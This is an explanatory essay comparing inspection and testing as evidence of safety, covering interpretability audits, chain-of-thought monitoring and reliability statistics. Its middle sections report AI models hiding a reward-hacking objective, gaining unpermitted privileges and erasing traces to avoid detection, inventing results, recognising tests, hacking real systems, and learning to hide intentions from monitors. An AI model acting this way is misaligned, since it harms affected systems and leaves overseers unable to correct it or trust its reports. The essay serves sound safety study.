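Even an accurate explanation may not help people notice a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw how the formula reached its prediction, and others saw only the prediction. The formula priced a few unusual apartments much too high, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw how the formula worked were worse at correcting these mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

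These participants judged one apartment at a time and had no reason to study the whole formula the way the doctors had studied the pneumonia rules. The result is therefore better evidence against showing explanations to a busy supervisor than against examining a system before anyone uses it.

All of these experiments are dated by the standards of today's AI models. They used small image networks and a price formula, and people who inspect today's language models use different methods. Adebayo and colleagues' check still applies to any new method, because an explanation that stays the same after someone scrambles the model cannot explain what the model learned.

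### Looking for a hidden objective

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, separates the activity inside a network into thousands of features. Each feature tends to be active when the text involves a particular idea, such as deception or a security risk. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

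Nobody has a full list of the faults in a real model, so it is hard to measure how well such tools find them. Researchers therefore plant a fault and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automatic graders used in training, and not to reveal this objective. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that graders favoured this.

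Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective within three days. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

This is weaker evidence for inspection than it appears, because the three successful teams had access to both the network's internals and its training data. The data included documents about the graders' flaws, so a team could learn a great deal by searching them without understanding the network. The teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and cleverly chosen messages, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Only one team lacked inside access, and another such team might have been luckier.

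A larger experiment gave a less favourable result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, in 56 language models. An AI investigator then talked to each model with the help of one extra tool and made up to ten guesses about what was wrong.

It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools had another AI program write many varied prompts for the model, and the most successful raised the figure to 58.0%. These tools rely on a model's outputs, so they are a form of outcome testing. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had light training against confessing, but made almost no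 difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model, and a tool that adjusted a model's internal signals towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

The investigator was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored a useful tool, failed to tell evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from the right evidence. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. The comparison also favoured testing, because the researchers chose behaviours that the right prompt would bring out. Prompting would do worse at finding a fault whose trigger the investigator never tried.

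In *How to train your model organism* (2026), investigators who questioned a model without access to its internals did better the more often it mentioned its planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. An authority most needs another method for models that rarely mention their biases, but the AuditBench results suggest that current inspection tools do not yet meet that need reliably.

### Audits before release in 2026

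Anthropic has used interpretability to examine its own models before releasing them. In April 2026, it described how it had monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training. It chose features for ideas such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and picked out the records in which those features were unusually active. An AI program sorted these records, and people then read the most worrying ones.

In one record, a feature that researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a computer for files about how its task would be graded, which it eventually found. In another, an early version of the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with extra privileges and wrote the code to erase itself afterwards. The model's comment gave a harmless reason, that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. Anthropic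 also used a second AI program to translate the model's internal activity into words, which produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection". Someone reading only the comment might have accepted the harmless reason, although the model had earlier called its method "sneaky". The final version did not show this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

Inspection also gave Anthropic information about its tests, which a model may recognise as tests. The company found internal signs, mostly unspoken, that the model was treating the conversation as a test in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated behaviour tests. Another 9.4% were unclear. It found such signs in about 0.3% of a sample of about 2,700 turns from ordinary work inside the company.

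The researchers then took an earlier version of the model, weakened its internal signals connected with being tested, and reran behaviour tests. The model misbehaved moderately more often, mostly by helping people with harmful requests. The original scores had therefore somewhat understated its misbehaviour. Counting passed tests could not have shown this, because those signals were part of the reason the model passed.

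Later audits reported similar findings. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task while its internal activity marked them as breaking the rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an early version that wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no means of running the game. The translation of its internal activity included the words "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found in this way pointed to significant misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with its developers' intentions.

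It is hard to tell how much inspection added to these audits. A person who checked which tools the model had could have spotted the invented game results without looking inside it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mostly examined conversations that its ordinary monitoring had already flagged, so the internal evidence helped explain known problems more than find new ones. The Mythos Preview audit is better evidence that inspection can find new problems, because auditors used the model's internal features to select the records.

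The translations can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that the translating program may invent details, and its figures for test recognition agreed only weakly with those from a second method. A feature's name also doesn't fully describe what it does. When researchers strengthened the feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a case where the model had been searching for passwords, it searched less and refused more often. Because these faults were not planted, nobody knows how many the audits missed. Anthropic was also judging its own product, so an authority would want outsiders to repeat the work.

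### Which faults can an inspector find?

Inspection has its clearest advantage over testing when a system gets the right answers for a reason that will stop working. The asthma rule, the hospital shortcut and the single sensor on the 737 MAX are faults of this kind. Each gives good results until conditions change. An inspector can object to the reason before then, but only if they can read it and know enough medicine or aviation to see what is wrong with it.

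Missing rules are harder to find by inspection. Someone checking the Warsaw software line by line would have found no mention of water. Inspecting a program also reveals little about faults that arise outside it, such as Knight Capital's failure to update a server.

The tools in these audits have a further limit when applied to language models, because they measured the activity inside a model while it processed particular texts. By contrast, someone who reads a program's code can see an instruction that has never run, and a proof covers inputs that no one has tried. In AuditBench, most of the tools that looked inside the model used 50 general prompts. If a harmful behaviour appears only in response to a rare trigger, and none of those prompts contains the trigger, the internal activity may look as harmless as the output. An authority that relies on these tools can learn more from the tests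 it runs, but it still has to find a test that includes the trigger.

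## How far can a language model's written reasoning be trusted as a warning?

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought during real work is already running when a rare trigger appears, so it doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, as an auditor does before release. But it can give a warning only if the chain of thought contains evidence of the danger and the monitor detects it.

### Why the text may carry real information

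Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard tasks a model must write out some of its reasoning. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, which writes text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, a transformer passes information through a fixed series of processing stages, called layers. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but information from a later layer can reach an earlier one only through the text the model has written, which it reads before producing the next piece.

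A calculation that needs more successive steps than a model's layers allow has to pass through the text it writes. The model uses this text as working memory, as a person uses paper for long division. Other people may not be able to follow the text, but models learn language from human writing, and by default they mostly keep using words with their usual meanings.

If the worst harms require long planning, as sabotage that must escape notice probably does, some of the plan should appear in the model's written reasoning. Models also tend to write out steps they could have done without writing them down. This helps a monitor too, but training can change this tendency.

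Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, especially once people trust AI with important work. An agent that already controls a pump or a trading account could do great harm with one short command, and could fail catastrophically without writing anything that would alert a monitor.

### Why the text may leave things out

Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding good final answers. This shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, by favouring whatever text leads to those answers. The model therefore has little reason to make its reasoning look harmless, and the text may reveal intentions that training would have punished in an answer. But this training doesn't reward a full account of what drove the answer either, so the reasoning may leave out whatever the model didn't need to write down, as people's notes to themselves do.

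Korbak and colleagues call monitoring this text a new but fragile opportunity. More training on results alone could make the text drift from readable English. Developers might reward shorter or more polite reasoning, or adopt new designs that let models reason at length without writing it out. Training a model to give pleasing answers could also change its written reasoning, because the same network produces both. The researchers recommend using monitoring alongside other safety methods, and want developers to publish measurements of how well it works. They warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety.

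### Reasoning that states a bad plan

Misbehaviour is easiest for a monitor to catch when the model writes down what it is about to do wrong. Models that cheat on their tasks have written phrases such as "Let's hack". In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues found that monitors reading the reasoning caught cheating on coding tasks very reliably, and more effectively than monitors that saw only the model's actions. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) found that when nobody had told the models to hide anything, monitors reading only the reasoning caught about 96–98% of misbehaviour, compared with 8–20% for monitors seeing only actions.

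Actions alone can be hard to interpret because the same action may be honest or dishonest. For example, a model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be failing on purpose. Its answers look the same either way, but its reasoning may show which it was. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers safety tests of one of the company's models, reading the reasoning matters less for highly destructive actions, because many of them are alarming enough on their own.

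A serious incident at OpenAI seems to belong to this case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity. That is the company's own judgement, and the monitor was not running at the time.

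It takes little skill to recognise a plan that a model states openly in its written reasoning, and researchers have often used weaker models as monitors for this purpose. It matters more that the monitor covers all of the work and that someone acts on its alarms. Knight Capital's staff received 97 readable error e-mails and did not act on them.

### Reasoning that contains a mistake

A model can also do harm while giving an innocent reason that happens to be false. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The most worrying involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to break into a fictional company. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

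The model published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages for threats. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model repeatedly described all this as a simulation in its reasoning.

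Anthropic checked whether the evidence supported that belief by showing each piece on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, for about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but the long run of earlier work seems to have biased its interpretation.

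When Anthropic later ran new reasoning monitors on the records, they missed this incident because the model's text led them, too, to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in the company's first report, in July 2026, which treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. The company later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

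The model may not have fully believed its claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran it from just before it committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Only an outright statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that its answer would stay private. It gave the simulation as its reason for going ahead, but part of the cause may have been a tendency to continue what it was already doing.

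A reader needs to know something the reasoning gets wrong to catch a mistake like this, as the doctors who rejected the asthma rule did. A monitor that checks only whether the argument sounds sensible may miss the mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, copies of the same model read the raw evidence much better when they weren't shown the first model's interpretation, so it may help to give a monitor the evidence without that interpretation.

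Anthropic found that a program that reviews each proposed action before it runs would also have stopped Mythos 5 in this incident. The same program mostly failed to stop a different model in another incident, which the reasoning monitors caught. These incidents are too few to show which kind of monitor is better, but they are a good reason to use both.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real cause

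The hardest case is a model that writes a sensible argument but leaves out what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested for this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint presumably influenced it, so an honest account should mention the professor.

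*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a further experiment, models that had learned in training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact rates depend on how the answers are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

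These results measure faithfulness, but a monitor may not need a faithful account. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that a model can take in a simple hint without writing anything, so its failure to mention one reveals little about behaviour that takes real thought. METR wrote 131 clues, from very simple to complicated, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models had failed on all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely, and a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

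METR examined 21,272 runs with clues too complicated to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. METR then gave a second model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of clue use and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs that hadn't used a clue. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning. For instance, if a model claimed that the numbers came to it in a dream, a reader could still see that no real solution led to the answer.

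The test was favourable to the monitor in some ways. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have led them to mention the clues more often. The honest runs came from problems that the models could sometimes solve, and the others from problems they could not, so the difference in difficulty may have made the two kinds of run easier to tell apart. A competent reader can also check mathematical reasoning independently, because a correct answer needs a valid derivation.

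Medical diagnosis offers no such check. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models hard cases with many diagnoses to choose from. They studied answers that a model gave less than 1% of the time without written reasoning, so the text could not simply be a justification for an answer the model already had. They then measured how much each fact about the patient mattered by removing it and running the model again.

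Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs when the record includes the patient's sex, and in 40% when it doesn't. At least 10 of every 50 correct answers given with that record, or 20%, depended on knowing the patient's sex. In general, if the rates with and without a fact are p₁ and p₀, the minimum share that depended on it is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. A reliable chain of thought should mention the fact's influence in at least that share of the correct answers.

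On one such task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. Sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, so these omissions were not necessarily medical mistakes, but a model might leave out a bad reason in the same way.

Bürger and colleagues explain how this can happen even when the model needs the written reasoning. For example, it might need to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but account for the patient's age in a single internal step. METR's complicated clues were different because the model had to work them out in writing. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable for influences that take many consecutive steps of processing, but they haven't shown this. They tested four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, which may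 not behave like the largest models.

Even an expert can't tell from reading one well-argued diagnosis whether the model left out a fact that influenced it. Someone has to change the input and run the model again, as in the fallen-tree example. Many such runs can show how often a fact matters, but not whether it decided a particular patient's diagnosis. Someone also has to suspect the right fact to test. A monitor reading the model's reasoning during treatment could therefore approve every case and miss a bias that affects all of them.

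### What training does to the text

A developer whose monitor finds bad intentions in a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise the model for writing them. Davies and Bearman, citing Baker and colleagues, warn that this gives the model an incentive to hide its intentions rather than change its behaviour. The model could then keep cheating while triggering fewer alarms. That would be worse than having no monitor, because the developer could take the drop in alarms as evidence that the model had become safer.

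Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured two ways in which training can damage a model's written reasoning. First, they rewarded an OpenAI model for reaching correct answers with shorter reasoning, an ordinary way to save computing costs. Another model rated how completely and clearly the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. After 200 rounds of training, the average score on a set of hard science questions had fallen modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48.

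Training a small model against a monitor reduced the reliability of its written reasoning far more. The researchers rewarded the model for passing visible tests of its code without alerting the monitor, then used hidden tests to identify code that didn't really work. A monitor that read the trained model's reasoning caught only 1.4% of its cheating.

They then tried to repair the text by rewarding reasoning that carries information about the answer. For each question, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and answer. The reward for a pair is

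log(probability of the answer given its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer given each of the sampled reasonings),

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the ratio is about 2.7 and the reward is positive. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero, because the reasoning would say nothing about which answer was coming.

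A model could exploit this measure by developing a private code that links its words to its answers. The researchers therefore also penalised the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. They didn't use feedback from any monitor, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to fool.

After this repair, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding length alone raised detection to only 3.9%, so longer reasoning explains little of the gain. For the model trained to be brief, the repair recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. These results are encouraging, but restoring informative reasoning is much harder than preserving it, and the repaired coding model still got most of its cheating past the monitor.

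### What the 2026 models show

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a set of tests for how well a monitor can work out what a model did. In some tests, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change affected the answer. In others, it has to identify which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model's output has a certain property, such as cheating. The score counts both the cases the monitor catches and those it correctly clears. Monitors generally did better when models wrote more, and those that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that could see only its actions.

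GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when monitors read only its reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when researchers compared longer pieces of reasoning, but it did not always disappear. On some health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers even though its reasoning appeared to argue independently of that opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so here the answers could reveal more than the reasoning.

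Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor. Some of this was real improvement, such as Astra's franker answers, but in one test Astra scored better only because it hid a leak of confidential data less skilfully. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra, so the better evidence from its actions didn't make up for the worse evidence from its reasoning.

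OpenAI also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by how long they would take a person. This weakens the working-memory argument, because a model now needs to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly train the reasoning in any significant way, so avoiding that kind of training may not be enough to keep models' reasoning readable.

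OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a monitor raised roughly half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour by Astra as by its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If the monitor relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could reflect missing evidence rather than better behaviour. The higher score from actions alone makes it less likely that this explains the whole difference. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought, and it expects to lose much of its confidence in current monitoring if later models continue the trend.

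Other companies have reported milder problems. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the reasoning readable and informative. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring to work:

- the model writes out reasoning and needs it for complex tasks;
- people can read it;
- it reflects what the model actually computed;
- the monitor recognises harmful behaviour;
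- reading the reasoning catches more than watching actions alone.

They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes a good measure of all five, although at least one company has reported on each of the five. The companies also use different tests, so an authority can't yet use their figures to choose the easiest model to monitor.

### Small risks over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a monitor that judges each one separately can approve a series of small risks that together amount to a large one. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the whole task a single risk budget. Each step uses up some of the budget, so an agent that has already taken risks is allowed less risk in later steps.

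Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes and gives each a risk score. It then averages the worst scores, giving the most weight to the very worst, and checks whether the result fits within the remaining budget. If it weighted these scores equally, the average would be the expected shortfall.

Suppose an agent has 4 units of its budget left and considers a step that uses no units in 95% of cases and 20 units in the other 5%. The step uses 1 unit on average, so a check based on the mean would allow it. Pan and colleagues' rule would reject it because the average over the worst 5% of cases is 20 units, which exceeds the remaining budget.

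The system was tested against attackers who plant instructions for the agent to follow. With Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, it cut the success rate of attacks placed in the user's request from 87.75% with no defence to 43.5%. For attacks hidden in material that the agent retrieved, the rate fell from 45.5% to 14%. The agent did its ordinary work about as well as before. On a second model, however, the system barely beat the best alternative against hidden instructions, with attacks succeeding 17.05% of the time compared with 17.5%.

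Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes helps, but the system can only weigh outcomes that appear in its sample. If it draws 20 outcomes and a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance, about 98% of its checks will not include the disaster. The remaining attack rates are also far too high for a system in which one successful attack could be catastrophic.

Pan and colleagues score the agent's actions and their context, so their experiments don't test whether reading the agent's written reasoning would help. A reasoning monitor could in principle supply another score that counts against the same budget, so that several mild warnings could add up to a reason to stop. It still wouldn't help with a dangerous step if the agent never wrote down the real cause.

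## Does inspection lower the risk of catastrophe more than further testing?

An authority with a fixed budget may have to choose between more inspection and more testing. Basili and Selby counted ordinary faults in small programs, and AuditBench counted behaviours that researchers had planted in language models. Neither study showed which method lowers the chance of a rare disaster more for the same money. Measuring this directly would be very hard, because researchers would have to run inspected systems and tested ones until both groups had produced enough disasters to compare.

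An authority can still work out how much confidence each kind of evidence would justify.

### No dangerous faults, or few failures

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, distinguish the claim that a program seldom fails, which testing supports, from the claim that it has no dangerous fault, which inspection, proof and careful development support. They call a program with no dangerous fault "perfect"; it would never fail dangerously, however long it ran.

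If P is the probability that the program is perfect, and q is its failure rate per use if it is not, the chance that it gets through T uses without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T.

As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but P stays the same. Someone who is justifiably 90% confident that there is no dangerous fault can therefore expect at least a 90% chance of no disaster over any period. Knowing only that the failure rate is low gives no such minimum, because even a tiny rate eventually produces a failure.

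Suppose an authority wants a 90% chance that a system never fails dangerously in its working life. The lifetimes below are Bertolino and Strigini's examples, and the other figures come from the formulas above.

| System | Uses in its lifetime | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean test runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant | 60 | 1 in 570 | 1,700 |
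| Flight-critical system in 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 1 in 34 million | 100 million |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | 1 in 28 billion | 85 billion |

In every row, the test has to be about 28 times as long as the system's whole working life. That is practical for a shutdown system that a plant uses twice a year but not feasible for the cars, so confidence in the cars has to rest largely on evidence that the fault is absent.

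However, claims of perfection are plausible only in narrow cases. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a limit. Another is a program with a formal proof that it cannot fail in one particular way. A neural network that drives a car fits neither description. Its assessor needs a weaker claim, such as confidence that the failure rate is very low, and a way to combine that claim with test results.

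### What prior confidence is worth in miles

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to say, before the test, how likely each possible failure rate is, and few people can justify that much detail. The conservative version requires only a statement that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most some very low figure. It then uses whichever set of detailed beliefs fits that statement and gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

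Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is no higher than p, which is larger than ε. In the worst case, a good system has a rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above p. Such a bad system breaks the claim, but fails so seldom that a test will struggle to expose it. After n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is about

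θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

For road deaths, Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The figures for 0.1 and 0.9 come from Zhao and colleagues, and the rest follow from the formula.

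| Prior confidence θ | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | none |

The classical method, which ignores prior confidence, requires 275 million miles. An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost the same distance, one who starts at 90% confidence needs a quarter of it, and a sceptic needs far more.

The saving also depends on how strong the prior claim is. If the evidence supports 90% confidence only in a death rate half that of human drivers, the fleet needs to drive 137 million miles instead of 69 million. A clean record cannot support any claim stricter than ε, however far the cars drive.

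Deaths during the test reverse the conservative method's advantage. To claim a death rate 20% below the human rate after 43 deaths, the classical method needs about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method with θ at 0.9 needs 79 billion. The conservative method allows for the possibility that a safe car would almost never kill anyone, so each death counts heavily against the belief that the car is safe.

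Prior confidence matters even more when a disaster could strike a whole fleet. For the machine that replaced a thousand operators, the claim is that the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.5%. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the chance is at most a hundredth of that, ten years without a disaster raise confidence in the claim to only 90.4%. Reaching 95% takes about 150 years without a disaster. That is shorter than the 600 years the classical method requires, but still too long to help anyone who has to decide now.

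*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes the same problem in aviation. The hours a new aircraft can fly before certification add almost no support to a claim of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so almost all of the confidence in that claim has to exist before the aircraft flies.

### How an inspector earns that confidence

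Treating inspection as the source of θ is an interpretation, because Zhao and colleagues designed their method to combine road tests with any earlier evidence, which can include simulated driving, itself a form of testing. They expect much of the earlier evidence, though, to come from checking designs, especially those of simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same approach to neural networks and bases prior confidence on how engineers built, trained and verified the network.

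On this interpretation, inspection and testing have an exchange rate. Write confidence as odds, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1. Suppose an inspection would catch a share d of the bad systems and would pass every good one. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − d), which is worth as much as

ln(1/(1 − d)) / (p − ε)

miles without a failure. An inspection that would catch half of the bad systems doubles the odds. In the road-death case, that equals about 64 million miles without a death. In the disaster case, it equals about 140 years without a disaster.

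Even a mediocre inspection can be more useful than any feasible amount of further testing, provided that somebody knows how often it catches bad systems. An inspector who starts out thinking a system is equally likely to be good or bad, and then finds nothing wrong, can be 90% confident that it is good only if the inspection would catch about 89% of bad systems. If the inspector believes the detection rate is 90% but it is really 30%, they will be 91% confident when only 59% is justified. Even with the best tools in AuditBench, only 58% of attempts found the planted behaviour.

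Engineers have been slow to collect the figures they would need to answer this question. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was gathering statistics on how often formal methods miss defects. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint about how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. They also objected to safety standards that translate good engineering practice directly into a failure rate. Good practice makes it more likely that a program has no dangerous faults, but it does not show how often the program would fail if it had one.

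*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes one way to earn prior confidence, which is to look at the record of earlier systems that went through the same checks. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the systems passing an inspection are sound, an authority would need 29 that passed and all proved to be sound. Finding out whether each one was sound takes years of use, so this approach runs into a version of the same problem as testing. Planting faults to see whether inspectors catch them gives an answer much faster, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

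Testing can also become more efficient. Feng and colleagues' simulator needed about 2,100 times fewer tests than ordinary simulated driving to estimate a crash rate. If the same reduction applied to deaths, 64 million miles would shrink to about 31,000 simulated ones. Further testing may therefore be the better use of effort if the simulator includes the danger, but only someone who examines the design has a chance of noticing a danger the simulator leaves out.

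### Grading the steps or grading the answer

Developers training a model face a similar choice between rewarding correct answers and rewarding correct reasoning. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two on school mathematics problems. Feedback on answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on each step, and it took less human labelling. But getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or a trained grader whose scores resembled such feedback. Among solutions with a correct answer, 3.4% had faulty reasoning in the paper's best results, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

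Checking only the answers would have shown little difference between the two methods. But the experiment did not test whether the faulty reasoning would fail under new conditions, and a wrong step in a school problem is far less serious than a catastrophe.

A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found that step feedback could improve the answers too. They used grading models to choose among many attempted solutions to harder mathematics problems. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on answers. Step feedback took more human work, because people had to label about 800,000 steps, while a computer could check the answers.

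Both experiments predate current models, and they used problems where people can agree whether a step is right. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks right may also teach it to write what the grader wants to read, as described earlier. A developer who has trained a model on its written steps should therefore treat those steps as weaker evidence of safety.

### What a software update costs

The calculations so far assume that the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues also considered a fleet that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives new software. The assessor has some confidence, but not certainty, that the new version is no worse than the old one.

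If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death to restore 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original version needed, even though the assessor now has more evidence and a favourable opinion of the update. More miles are needed because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the original version was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

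A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would need 34 weeks to cover 170 million miles, but less than four to cover 19 million. Examining the change is therefore valuable if it can raise confidence from 80% to 99%. A reviewer of hand-written code can compare the two versions and concentrate on what differs. Retraining a neural network may change all of its numbers, so the reviewer has no short list of differences to read. Waymo's school-bus problem came from a change to prediction software whose effect on stopping for buses was not obvious.

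A change of surroundings raises the same difficulty, even if the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car driving in the same city in winter and then in summer. Dangerous situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. But 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less because it cannot remove doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. The example leaves out software updates, which they plan to add in later work.

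Poor records can make the evidence look better than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm. Some records count failures without distinguishing the two kinds. This makes no difference until a failure occurs. After a single failure, an assessor using such records can underestimate by a factor of about a thousand how much more evidence is needed. Under weaker starting assumptions, an assessor with detailed records would find that no amount of further success could restore the lost confidence.

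A good system might be almost incapable of one kind of failure, so a failure of that kind would strongly suggest that the system is not good. A count of failures alone doesn't show which kind occurred. Somebody therefore needs to read what happened in each failure, even in a programme that relies mainly on testing.

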